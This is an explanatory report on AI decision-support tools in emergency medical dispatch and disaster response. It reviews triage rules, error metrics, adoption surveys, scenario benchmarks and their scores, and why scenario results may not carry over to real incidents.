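# AI decision support in emergency response: what scenario tests show and how its use should be limited

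## What AI tools do in an emergency, and how their errors are counted

Emergency medical services often have fewer crews than calls, so much of their work is triage, which means ranking callers and casualties by urgency. Researchers and software companies now offer artificial intelligence (AI) tools for many of these rankings. Most are decision support tools, which recommend a priority, category or allocation to a person who makes the decision. Disaster agencies have the same problem on a larger scale when they decide which districts should get convoys first.

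A wrong recommendation causes different harm at different points in this chain. Following one patient through it is the easiest way to see where AI tools are used.

### From the call to the hospital

When someone collapses and a relative rings the emergency number, the call-taker has to work out what is wrong from the account of a frightened person who may not know whether the patient is breathing. If the patient's heart has stopped (a cardiac arrest), someone must start chest compressions within minutes, so software that detects signs of an arrest in the call and alerts the call-taker could save time. Much of the published work is about this first step. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, of which 11 concerned recognising or classifying the patient's condition. Three dealt with detecting cardiac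 arrest during the call. Others dealt with predicting several time-critical conditions together (including sepsis and heart attack), grading road injuries by severity or sorting patients with chest pain by risk.

Once the dispatch centre knows what is wrong, it still has to decide whether an ambulance should come with lights and sirens, and which call goes first if several are waiting. Lee and colleagues found three studies of this step. One predicted which traffic crashes need a lights-and-sirens response, another picked the most urgent request for an ambulance, and a third ranked low-acuity patients by risk for times when ambulances run short.

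The next step is choosing a vehicle, where AI tools forecast demand, suggest where idle ambulances should wait, or plan routes through traffic. This is the most common use in the 16 studies from low- and middle-income countries that Mallon, Lippert and colleagues (2025) collected in *Utilising artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems*. In one of them, Ji and colleagues used 23,549 ambulance requests from China to simulate a service in which a neural network repositioned the ambulances and every driver followed its instructions. In the simulation, average pickup time fell by about 100 seconds, roughly a fifth, and the share of patients picked up within ten minutes rose from 78.6% to 83.8%.

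A crew sent to one man in a kitchen has nobody else to sort. If the call were about a bus crash, the first crew to arrive would have to rank dozens of people before treating any of them, usually with a short rule such as START, explained below. A tool at this point takes a description or a set of vital signs and suggests a category. At the hospital door, a nurse sorts the patient again, often on a five-level scale; the top three levels of the Korean one are resuscitation, emergent and urgent. The nurse can see and touch the patient, and can look again in ten minutes. The call-taker can only hear the caller, so the call is the hardest stage to get right. It is also one of the worst stages for a mistake, which can delay everything that follows.

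In a disaster, AI tools assess places rather than individual patients. Damage-mapping software compares aerial or satellite images from before and after an earthquake or flood and marks the buildings that have probably collapsed. Coordinators use the map to decide where rescue teams go first. Allocation software proposes how to divide crews, vehicles, hospital beds or supplies among districts, based on which roads are open. *AI in Disaster Medicine*, a 2026 review by Peralta, Msheik and colleagues, covered 168 studies, of which 31 were about prediction and forecasting, 30 about detection and early warning, 17 about coordination, routing and logistics, and 16 about allocating resources. A district that is ranked too low may be worse off than a caller who is, because its residents cannot ring again if their phone mast is down.

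### Two kinds of software, and two degrees of authority

Many of these tools are trained classifiers. Developers fit a model to several thousand past cases with known answers, and the model then turns the details of a new case into a number, such as the probability of cardiac arrest. They also choose a threshold, and the tool gives an alert whenever the number exceeds it. A classifier answers only one question, always in the same form. A large language model is instead trained on a large body of general text, and a user gives it a description of the patient with an instruction such as "assign a triage category". It can handle free text and questions that nobody anticipated, but its answer may change with the wording of the instruction or from one run to the next.

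We can infer little about the second kind from results for the first, and almost all research on call-taking still concerns the first. Lee and colleagues found that only two of their 18 studies used a language model as the main model. In one, researchers compared a model's choices with those of experts on scenarios. In the other, they used language models to simulate conversations between dispatchers and callers. Neither study involved a live call. Lee and colleagues left out preprints and conference papers, where much language-model research first appears, so the true number of experiments is higher, but the missing papers would change the overall finding only if they reported a live deployment.

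Tools also differ in how much authority they have. Some only give advice, showing an alert or a suggested priority that a person accepts or ignores. Others act automatically, answering the call, closing the request or sending the vehicle. Automatic action is already used for low-risk work. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) describes short-staffed centres that use AI to handle non-emergency calls. Little can go wrong if a person has first established that the call is not an emergency, but if the software decides that too, it is performing triage with nobody checking it.

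Official descriptions do not always separate decision support from automation. In a fact sheet on emergency calls, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, calls AI a decision-support tool but also praises it for "automating initial detection and triage". CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is more careful. Its *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) also uses the term decision support, but adds that centres need to evaluate the effects on operability, interoperability, security and resiliency before they bring such tools into operations. Intrado (2026), a company that sells emergency-call technology, goes furthest and states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. This position is sensible, but it does not address software whose advice is followed automatically. If software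 re-sorts the queue of waiting calls every minute, the order is formally advice, but a dispatcher with thirty calls waiting who takes the top one each time has in practice handed over the decision.

### START, step by step

START stands for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Syn-STARTS*, describe it as the most widely adopted standard for triage in mass casualty incidents, and many tests of AI triage use it as the answer key. It sorts people into four colour-coded categories: green (minor), yellow (delayed), red (immediate) and black (deceased or expected to die). A rescuer applies it in this order:

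1. **Walking.** Rescuers ask everyone who can walk to move to a collection point. Those who do are green for the time being.
2. **Breathing.** If a person who cannot walk is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. No breath after that means black; if breathing starts, red. Anyone breathing faster than 30 times a minute is also red.
3. **Circulation.** The rescuer feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses a fingernail and times how long its colour takes to return (capillary refill). No pulse, or a refill time above two seconds, means red.
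4. **Consciousness.** A person who cannot follow a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand", is red. One who can is yellow.

The first red or black finding ends the check. Hagiwara and colleagues give the example of a 27-year-old woman with a severe head injury after a vehicle crash. She cannot walk and is breathing 32 times a minute, so she is red at the second step and the rescuer moves on. At 28 breaths a minute, she would have passed that step. She would also have passed the next one, because she has a wrist pulse and her capillary refill takes one second. She would still have been red, because she is confused and does not obey commands. A man beside her with a broken thigh, who is breathing 20 times a minute, has a good pulse and can answer, is yellow. His pain does not affect the category.

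START is deliberately crude. It ignores age, the kind of injury and how the patient is likely to be in an hour. Rescuers use it to save as many people as possible when there are few rescuers, which is why they pass by patients tagged black. Given the vital signs, a few lines of ordinary code can apply it without error. A language model adds the ability to work from a written description, so a test with START as the answer key measures whether the model extracts the findings and follows the rule, not whether the rule puts the right patients first. START's record in a real disaster, discussed later, is relevant to that second question.

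### How to count the errors

Testers score a tool by comparing its output with a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. This label may come from a rule like START, a panel of experts, the ambulance crew's findings or the hospital's diagnosis. A tool can score well against one of these and badly against another.

In an invented example of 1,000 emergency calls, ambulance crews later confirm cardiac arrest in 50 of them. The crews' finding is the reference label.

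| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gives an alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool gives no alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the other calls that it correctly does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). Under-triage means ranking a case as less urgent than it is, as happened to the ten patients whose arrest the tool missed. Over-triage means ranking a case as more urgent than it is, as happened with the 95 false alerts.

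Researchers use different denominators for over-triage. Some divide the 95 false alerts by the 950 calls without an arrest and report 10%, while others divide by the 135 alerts and report 70%. An over-triage rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the denominator is stated. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because this tool is right in 895 of 1,000 calls (89.5%), while a tool that never gave an alert would be right in 950 and miss every cardiac arrest.

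Positive predictive value also depends on how common the emergency is. Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, works in a centre where the 50 arrests come among 10,000 calls. It still catches 40, but 10% of the other 9,950 calls now produce 995 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 25 is correct. In a test set where half the cases are arrests, 89% of alerts would be correct. Staff at the centre might well learn to ignore the alerts, and they could not have predicted this problem from the test results.

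If developers lower the threshold, the tool catches more cardiac arrests but produces more false alerts. Raising it has the opposite effect. No formula gives the right setting, because it depends on how much harm a missed arrest does compared with sending an ambulance unnecessarily, and the harm from an unnecessary dispatch rises steeply when no other ambulance is free.

With four categories instead of two, the size of an error also matters, and a single under-triage percentage does not show it. A red patient placed in yellow may wait an extra hour for treatment. If she is placed in green she may die, and if she is placed in black she nearly always will, because the rescuers will not come back until they have treated the others.

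### How far adoption and evidence have come

In the United States, AI has become common in emergency call centres, though seldom for triage. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents wanted AI to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. The 42% figure needs some care because "evaluating" can mean little more than having seen a demonstration, and several respondents may work at the same centre. Carey also does not name the survey's organiser or sponsor in the headline or summary, and sponsors in this field are often companies with something to sell.

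Other counts come from such companies. Intrado reports that nearly half of emergency-call professionals use AI. Verizon (2026), which sells communications networks to public safety agencies, commissioned Lexipol Media Group to survey those agencies and reported daily AI use of nearly 32%, almost three times the 2025 level. These surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so their results cannot be combined to show a trend. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* provides a more useful breakdown by task. Among centres that had adopted AI, 25% used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while only 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants. Yet 49% of respondents named automated triage as something that would most relieve their workload, so demand for it far exceeds its use.

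Few published studies of AI in disaster medicine test whether a tool works outside the place that built it. External validation does this by testing the tool on data independent of its development, such as data from another city's service. Prospective validation, in which researchers finalize the tool and then test it on new cases as they arrive, provides stronger evidence. Peralta and colleagues found external validation in 13 of their 168 disaster-medicine studies (7.7%) and prospective real-world validation in two (1.2%). Another 57 had only internal experiments, 31 relied on simulation, and 34 reported no validation at all. These counts cover only publications. An agency or vendor may hold unreleased test results, but a buyer cannot assess them.

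External validation is no better in medical dispatch, even though calls arrive every day and leave records. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 developed a model from past records. None of the 11 tested its model on independent outside data or checked calibration, meaning whether about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The literature on poorer countries is similar. Of the 16 studies in Mallon and colleagues' review, 15 were retrospective, nine came from China, and none used data from a low-income country. Dispatch also has two randomised trials, the design that comes closest to showing whether a tool helps. Lee and colleagues judged one to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other, and together the trials showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

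## How test scenarios are made, and what AI models score on them

Developers can rarely test a decision support tool in a mass casualty incident, because such incidents are uncommon and rescuers have little time to keep records. Most researchers therefore create their own test cases. Each case contains the text or data given to the tool and a reference label. A case written by an expert is called a hand-written scenario, or often a vignette in medical journals. A case generated by rules, a simulator or a language model is called a synthetic scenario.

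The methods differ mainly in where the label comes from, which determines what a score means. A 44-year-old man with a neck wound appears in two of the projects below, and his case shows how much can change between methods.

### Cases that experts write

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) uses 87 patient descriptions from training material for START and for JumpSTART, its version for children, with the trainers' answers as reference labels. One description, labelled red, is of the man with the neck wound. His capillary refill takes four seconds, he does not follow simple commands, and he is dripping blood, though the bandages hide whether it is spurting.

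He is also red under START, based on his refill time alone. But the text does not mention whether he can walk or how fast he is breathing, the first two things a rescuer using START would check. These gaps don't change his label, but they matter more for a drunk 21-year-old with a deformed arm who is shouting that it hurts. He is labelled green, which under START means he can walk, but the text doesn't say whether he can. A 42-year-old on a stretcher who has stopped breathing is labelled black, although START requires a rescuer to open his airway first. A trainee could ask the instructor about either man, but a language model has only the text and must guess what the author meant.

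Scoring a model on these cases assumes that the trainer's answer is right and that the text contains enough information to reach it. The evidence that the cases are realistic is that trainers use them to prepare medical staff for mass casualty incidents. Kirch and colleagues designed their benchmark to test machine ethics, and they have a good argument that it is more realistic than the invented stories common in that field, which paid crowd workers often label. But only 54 of the cases involve adults, and only three of those are in the black triage category, too few to show how a model treats the dying.

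### Cases from a simulator

Simulators can produce thousands of simulated casualties for tests. *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making* is a poster from the software company Kitware by Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues. They took 1,000 casualties from a synthetic population based on army demographic and injury profiles, and ran each through the Pulse Physiology Engine, open-source software that computes how a body responds to injury. After 15 simulated minutes, a program sorted each casualty by three triage rules: START, the American SALT and the British military BCD Sieve. These results became the reference labels. The team then wrote a description of each casualty's condition at that point and ran the simulation for another 45 minutes.

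In this system, the man with the neck wound would be described by numbers for his age, build and severity of injury. The engine would simulate 15 minutes of bleeding, and the program would then read his vital signs. If he had lost enough blood, he would be labelled red, as in the training material. Two minutes after the injury, however, he might still have passed every check and been labelled yellow, and after 40 minutes he might have been labelled black. His label therefore depends on when he is assessed. It also depends on which triage rule is used, because START, SALT and the BCD Sieve can disagree about the same patient.

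The extra 45 minutes are the best feature of this design because they let researchers check whether a casualty sorted in a certain way would have survived, which they can't do with a training card. The result depends on how accurate the engine and the injury profiles are, and profiles of soldiers may be a poor match for the casualties of a bus crash.

### Cases that a language model writes to fit a label

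Hagiwara and colleagues start with the label instead. Their Syn-STARTS software picks a colour, such as red, and prompts Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, to generate a patient who fits it. The prompt contains the START rule and some worked examples. The model returns the colour, a list of findings (walking, breathing, circulation, obeying commands) and a one- or two-sentence description.

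Software then checks each case in three ways. It applies START to the findings and checks whether they lead to the case's colour. It looks for impossible combinations, such as a patient who can walk but has no pulse at the wrist. Finally, it compares the description with the findings. Hagiwara and colleagues discarded every case that failed a check and kept 2,000, with 500 of each colour.

The man with the neck wound is one of their worked examples. To fit him into the format, they gave him a breathing rate of 28 and recorded that he cannot walk, though neither fact is in the trainers' text. The cases that the model then wrote fit the format more neatly. One is a 25-year-old man with a severe head injury who is bleeding from the ears and nose, confused, and breathing 38 times a minute. Code has confirmed that his label follows from START, which cannot be confirmed for the drunk man with the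 broken arm. But his description also gives his breathing rate, which is enough to decide the label.

To check realism, Hagiwara and colleagues showed three doctors 20 pairs of cases, each with one synthetic and one hand-written case of the same colour. The doctors could not reliably pick out the synthetic one, but the test was too small for this to be strong evidence. A doctor needs 15 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level, and one who could spot the synthetic case 65% of the time would get that many in only about a quarter of such tests. The synthetic cases also have a smaller vocabulary, with about 187 different words in a set of 54, compared with 310 in the 54 hand-written cases. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that more varied language would make it harder for software to check that the text matches the findings.

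### Simulated calls and reconstructed conversations

Callers give information over several minutes, in answer to questions, so a short description is a poor test for a tool that supports call-takers. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole conversation with two language-model agents, one playing the caller and the other the dispatcher. Each call starts from a patient profile in MIMIC-III, a database of American hospital records. The system picks one of six kinds of caller, such as a bystander or someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language, and generates a setting. At every turn, a classifier assigns the call to one of 32 complaints, and the dispatcher agent receives the instructions for that complaint.

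These calls have no reference label. Instead, four physicians rated 100 of them on a questionnaire. They judged that the dispatcher agent gave advice in 91% of calls and contacted the right other services in 94%. However, the physicians differed significantly on whether it contacted the right services, and the questionnaire did not cover whether the call received the right priority. Li and colleagues also report simulated response times, such as 1.8 seconds for life-critical events, but they calculated these from the number of utterances, so the times don't measure how fast the system would answer a real caller.

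The bigger problem is that both agents draw on the same medical knowledge base and the same five real call transcripts. The simulated caller is therefore likely to describe a stroke in much the same terms as the dispatcher's instructions, which real callers have not read. Li and colleagues suggest using the system to train dispatchers and evaluate protocols, and it seems better suited to those uses than to measuring how accurate a tool would be.

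*EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,417 reports of real emergencies, written by ambulance crews in one American region between 2017 and 2020. Each report is marked with one or more of 43 treatment protocols, which serve as the reference labels. Language-model agents plan a conversation from each report, write it and revise it. Software checks that the medical facts match the report and that the topics come in the order crews follow. This process produced 4,414 conversations, with an average of five speakers and 114 utterances.

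A label that a real crew chose is clearly better than one that software chose, but the conversation is still invented. Crews usually complete a report once they know what they treated, so a conversation built from it may point to the answer earlier and more plainly than the real one did. One emergency medical professional reviewed 43 of the conversations and judged 91% of the utterances realistic, which leaves about ten unrealistic lines in an average conversation. In the same sample, about 17% of the medical facts in the reports were missing from the dialogue, partly because the checking software recognised only 62% of the medical concepts that a human reader found.

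Ge and colleagues used the conversations mainly as training material. They trained a small language model (Qwen3-4B, from 2025) to name the right protocol as a conversation unfolds, and tested it on 60 separate dialogues. Trained only on 89 non-synthetic dialogues, the model gave the right final answer in 67% of cases. Adding the synthetic conversations raised this to 84%, slightly above the 81% scored by a model eight times the size without such training. They call the test dialogues "real-world", but their own comparison of datasets lists both sources as role-play, so the gain was measured on acted emergencies.

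### Hospital records with the laboratory results removed

Hospital records show what happened to each patient, so researchers don't have to invent labels. But hospital staff know far more about a patient than a medic at the roadside does. Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) tried to close this gap in *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, using data from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They prepared two versions of each emergency department visit. The full version includes the laboratory results from the first hour. The field version leaves these out and keeps age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and simple observations. Patients count as positive if they had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours or died in hospital.

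This criterion differs from START's. If surgeons repaired the neck wound and the man went to an ordinary ward, he would be a negative case here but still red under START.

The field version also includes the urgency rating given at the hospital's triage desk, which no field medic has. That rating was among the most influential inputs in the models that Sebastian and colleagues trained, so the simulated medic relies partly on a hospital nurse's judgement.

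The published results cover only a demonstration sample of 64 patients and 222 visits, none of which ended in death. Sebastian and colleagues used language models only to help prepare the data, and made the predictions with conventional classifiers. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The best classifier scored 0.73 on the full version and 0.79 on the field version, which omits laboratory results. These scores don't show that medics are better off without blood tests, because the classifiers were tested on about 67 visits and one of them went from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.79 when the laboratory results were removed. Sebastian and colleagues suspect noise in the small sample and plan to repeat the work on the full database.

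### What models score when they sort casualties

Researchers were testing language models on START by 2024. Hagiwara and colleagues describe a study in which Franc and colleagues made 380 simulated patients from a Canadian disaster database and had ChatGPT tag each one repeatedly under differently worded prompts. Franc's team borrowed the design from engineering, where it shows whether a measuring instrument gives consistent readings and whether they depend on who is using it. The team did not release the simulated patients, so others can't rerun the test on a newer model. Also in 2024, Le and colleagues tested ChatGPT on START and on a hospital triage scale. Sebastian and colleagues put its accuracy there at about 80%.

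Kirch and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on their 87 cases, and all except the smallest, Mistral 7B, did consistently better than guessing. They gave each model every case with three descriptions of the categories and five versions of the instructions. Plain, factual wording worked best. Adding a paragraph of ethical advice either made no difference or made the answers worse, even when the advice was to do the most good for the most people, which is the purpose of START. Their regression implies that this advice cut GPT-4's chance of tagging a typical case correctly from about 78% to 59%. When the instructions cast GPT-4 as the assistant of a profit-driven medical company, the chance fell to about 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. That instruction affected Claude 3 Opus, a model of similar general ability, much less.

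Commercial models mostly erred by assigning patients too much care, and the two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, by assigning too little. These errors resemble over-triage and under-triage but do not quite match them, because Kirch and colleagues rank the triage categories by the resources they use. They place black (dying) above green (lightly injured), since the dying still receive palliative care, so tagging a lightly injured woman as dying counts as too much care.

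Hagiwara and colleagues later reran the 54 adult cases with Claude Opus 4 in place of Claude 3 Opus, which was no longer available. They compared the results with synthetic sets that had the same mix of colours.

| Model | Released | Correct on 54 hand-written cases | Correct on synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 29% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 57% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 72% | 85% |
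| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 57% | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 66% | 92% |

The paper treats the 0.92 correlation between models' synthetic and hand-written scores as proof that synthetic cases can replace hand-written ones. Most of that correlation comes from Mistral 7B, which scores poorly on both sets, and among the other five models it is about 0.55. Claude Opus 4 scores highest on the synthetic cases and GPT-4 on the hand-written ones, though GPT-4's lead is about three of 54 cases. Claude Opus 4 got about one in twelve synthetic cases wrong but one in three of the trainers' hand-written cases, so a buyer who saw only the synthetic scores would overestimate its accuracy.

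The missing findings probably explain part of the difference. A synthetic description usually includes the fact that determines the colour, while a hand-written one may leave the reader to infer it. If so, some of the errors on the hand-written cases are disagreements with the author rather than failures of triage, and 66% understates the model's ability. But descriptions in a real incident will also have gaps, so the higher score is no safer to rely on.

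The scores in these two tests measure how often a model's own judgement agrees with START, because the instructions do not contain START's steps. Kirch and colleagues told the models that a bomb had exploded at a football stadium and described the four categories in general terms. For example, "immediate" was for patients who need attention within an hour to survive. Hagiwara and colleagues reused these instructions. A model given START's steps might do considerably better.

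Veenhuis and colleagues tested this with ALIGN, their system for making a language model's decisions follow a chosen protocol. Without a protocol, the model (which the poster's text does not name) tended to under-triage, with more green and yellow tags than red ones, and its tags did not match any of the three rules well. Adding a rule to the instructions improved the match, and adding worked examples improved it further. The match was best with START. Under SALT and the BCD Sieve, the worked examples also led the model to wrongly tag more yellow patients as red, and Veenhuis and colleagues suspect this was because too few of the examples were yellow. They describe a dataset of more than 10,000 labelled casualties, but they simulated only 1,000 of them for the test.

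Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is the newest model named in any of these casualty tests. Several generations of models have appeared since then, and the scores above don't show whether they would do better or worse.

### Hazardous materials and disaster management

A crew that arrives at a leaking tanker has to identify the chemical and decide how far back to move people. In North America, crews can look this up in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a manual of about 400 pages. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) used the book as the answer key for a test covering 1,035 chemicals. Of the six language models tested, none newer than 2024, GPT-4o did best overall. It correctly matched everyday chemical names with official numbers and formulas in 68.0% of cases, and it scored 63.9% on 865 multiple-choice questions from public safety quizzes. Another language model marked its safety recommendations,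 giving half marks for partly correct answers, and they earned 52.7% of the available marks.

The models' errors with numbers are more worrying than any of these averages. When the guidebook gave a figure, such as an evacuation distance of 330 feet, the models gave a figure of the right kind only 20% of the time. When GPT-4o did, its average error was twice the correct value. An overestimate of that size would turn 330 feet into 990. ChemLLM, a model trained specially on chemistry, was off by a factor of about 120. The models mostly erred on the high side, which protects the public but can cause unnecessary evacuations.

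Surana and colleagues did not let the models consult the guidebook, so their test is strong evidence against relying on a general chatbot to answer questions about a chemical leak from memory. It is much weaker evidence about a tool that looks up the right page first, which the researchers name as the next thing to test.

A model that looks things up during a disaster will find irrelevant and misleading passages along with the right one. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, on 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster, written from passages in real reports. The models answered under three conditions: from memory, with the correct passage, and with the correct passage shuffled among four distracting ones. Performance fell sharply in the last condition, and the strongest models also did worse. Rankings on a well-known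 test of general knowledge did not reliably predict which models would do well. The answer key seems sound, since human experts who independently answered 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions agreed with it on 95.4% of them.

Several members of the same team also tested whether language models can plan the analysis that a coordinator needs. A request for a map of likely flood depths, for instance, might require forecasting rainfall, converting the data and running a flood model, in that order and with the right files passed between steps. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 233 such requests, built around 26 existing tools. Many of the tools are easily confused, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light. A plan counted as correct only if every step, input and connection matched the reference plan.

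DisasterBench is the only test here with models released in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of the 14 models, at 73.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 65.7%. All models did much worse when a plan needed more than two steps. The scoring is strict, so a plan with one wrong file name fails just as a nonsensical plan does. That seems fair for software that would run the plan unattended, but a human analyst might correct the file name in seconds. DisasterBench does not cover the allocation of crews or supplies, so even a perfect plan would not settle which district should get boats.

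Chen and colleagues tried five ways of prompting each model. The choice of method mattered much less than the gap between the leading models and the small ones, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored anywhere from 34% to 62% depending on the method. Together with the effects of wording on GPT-4 and of the written protocol on ALIGN, this suggests that a score depends on the instructions as well as the model. A vendor who quotes a benchmark result for the underlying model therefore hasn't shown how well the product performs.

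### What a good score establishes

Later sections explain why a tool that does well on scenarios may still fail in a real incident, and how scenario results compare with results on real patients. Scenario tests still serve several purposes that real incidents can't.

One use of test scenarios is to check whether a tool follows the rule its owner has adopted. If a service uses START, it can generate several hundred patients on either side of each threshold, for example at 28 and 32 breaths a minute, and see whether the tool changes its answer where it should. Code can compute the correct answers, so people don't have to debate them. A good result shows that the tool applies the rule correctly when the findings are clearly stated.

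Scenarios are also the only clean way to test consistency, because a real patient is usually described once, by one person. A tester can describe the same patient in ten ways, with the facts in a different order, with spelling mistakes, or in the words of a frightened relative, and count how often the category changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct category, since a tool that puts the same patient in both red and yellow is wrong at least once. Testers can also change details that should make no difference to the category. Hagiwara and colleagues suggest varying age and sex, or how upset the patient is, while keeping the vital signs the same.

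Synthetic scenarios can also be used to test a tool on rare cases. A service may handle one chemical leak in a decade, so a replay test, which runs a tool on records of past cases, would contain one such leak or none. Testers who add synthetic cases need to report each category separately, because overall accuracy depends on the mix. When Hagiwara and colleagues changed the mix of colours to equal shares, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 78%, with the same model and method. The number of cases also matters. If a tool makes no serious error in 54 cases, its true rate of serious errors on similar cases could still be above 5%. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit is about 0.6%.

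Vendors update their models often, sometimes without much notice, so it is important to rerun a fixed set of scenarios and compare the results case by case, which can reveal what an update has broken. With fresh sets of 200 cases, the accuracy of most models in the Syn-STARTS experiments varied by about two percentage points from set to set, enough to hide a small decline. Overall accuracy can hide a larger one. For example, a tool might get 164 of 200 cases right both before and after an update, but now get ten minor cases right that it used to get wrong and ten red cases wrong that it used to get right. The update would have made the tool more dangerous without changing its score.

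A bad score is much more informative than a good one, because constructed cases are usually easier than real ones. The findings are correct, the text is legible and nobody is shouting. If a tool ranks a confused man breathing 38 times a minute as yellow when the description states both facts, it is unlikely to do better when a bystander describes him over a poor phone line. An agency can reject the tool on that evidence alone, without exposing any patient to it. The agency should first read the failed cases and check their labels, because some may resemble the case of the drunk man with the broken arm, whose label depends on a fact missing from the description.

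## Why a score on scenarios may not hold in an incident

Suppose a vendor reports that its tool sorted 90% of test scenarios correctly, and a dispatch centre wants to know how often it will be right next winter. The 90% will hold only if next winter's calls resemble the scenarios in every way that affects the tool's errors. The scenario-to-incident gap is the difference between a tool's results on constructed cases and its results in real incidents. Statisticians call the general problem dataset shift, and their notation helps show which parts of the gap a tester can correct at a desk.

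### The gap as a formula

Let the loss of a recommendation be the harm it does compared with the right one, so that a correct recommendation has a loss of zero. Sort all possible cases into kinds, such as cardiac arrests reported over a clear line and cardiac arrests reported over a bad one. For each kind c, let q(c) be its share of the test, p(c) its share of real incidents, and L(c) the tool's average loss on it. Then:

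- Expected loss in the test = Σ q(c) × L(c)
- Expected loss in real incidents = Σ p(c) × L(c)

A scenario score estimates the first sum, while the agency needs the second. A tester who knows both sets of shares can get from one to the other by giving each test case the weight w(c) = p(c) / q(c):

- Expected loss in real incidents = Σ q(c) × w(c) × L(c)

Importance weighting can correct a test score without running more cases, by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are more common in real use than in the test, and less to those that are rarer. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) suggests it for medical prediction models when research volunteers differ from the patients who will use the models. In an invented example, 80 of 100 test calls come over a clear line and 20 over a bad one. The tool misjudges 5% of the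 clear calls and 30% of the bad ones, so its error rate in the test is 10%. If half of all real calls come over bad lines, each clear call gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each bad one a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which raises the expected error rate to 17.5%.

Now suppose that one real call in ten is in a language that none of the test calls uses. The weight for those calls would be 0.1 / 0, which is undefined. If the other nine-tenths still have an error rate of 17.5%, the overall rate could range from about 16%, if the tool never errs in the new language, to about 26%, if it always does. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men, which no weighting can turn into a sample of the general population. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that every kind of case that occurs in the target population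 must have at least some minimum probability in the test. Otherwise, the real loss can't be reliably estimated without further assumptions, however many cases the test contains.

A few test scenarios that resemble real incidents may be little better than none. *Mandoline* (2021) ran a simulation with 10,000 test cases and 10,000 target cases, in which every target case had a feature that very few test cases had. The weighting relied almost entirely on those few test cases, and the corrected estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. A tester with 2,000 tidy scenarios and three messy ones would have the same problem predicting results on messy calls.

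The formula also assumes that L(c) is the same in the test as in the field. This assumption fails if a scripted "bad line" is easier to follow than a real one, or if the reference label is wrong.

### Missing, late and contradictory facts

A written scenario may include a conclusion that the call-taker would have to reach in a real incident. For example, a woman rings to say that her husband has collapsed but is breathing, because she mistakes his occasional gasps for breathing. A minute later a neighbour takes the phone and says that his chest isn't moving. In a written scenario, all this might appear as "unresponsive, not breathing".

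The best measurement of this effect comes from hospital triage. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 425 cases in two forms: the completed hospital record and a simulated conversation between nurse and patient, which the models received in increasingly long portions. The models assigned each case one of five urgency levels. The researchers scored agreement with the reference label on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, with larger errors counting more than smaller ones.

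On completed records, the six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. On the conversations, all six scored lower at every point, even when they had the entire exchange. When each model had to decide for itself when it had enough information to assign a level, the best scored 0.295 on a sample of 50 conversations, and two small ones scored almost exactly at chance. Three emergency clinicians who read the same 50 conversations waited longer before deciding and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations evidently contained the necessary facts.

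Srirag and colleagues traced the failure to the opening of the conversation. Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint, changed the models' agreement with the labels, while deleting later turns barely affected it. When asked, the models could pick out warning signs from those later turns, but the warning signs did not improve the models' urgency ratings. Every model under-triaged the most urgent patients at every stage. The problem persisted when the models' extended reasoning was switched on, and it also appeared in 50 conversations written by clinicians. A tool with this fault would do well on scenarios that put everything in the first sentence and badly on the woman's call, where the decisive fact comes later, with the neighbour.

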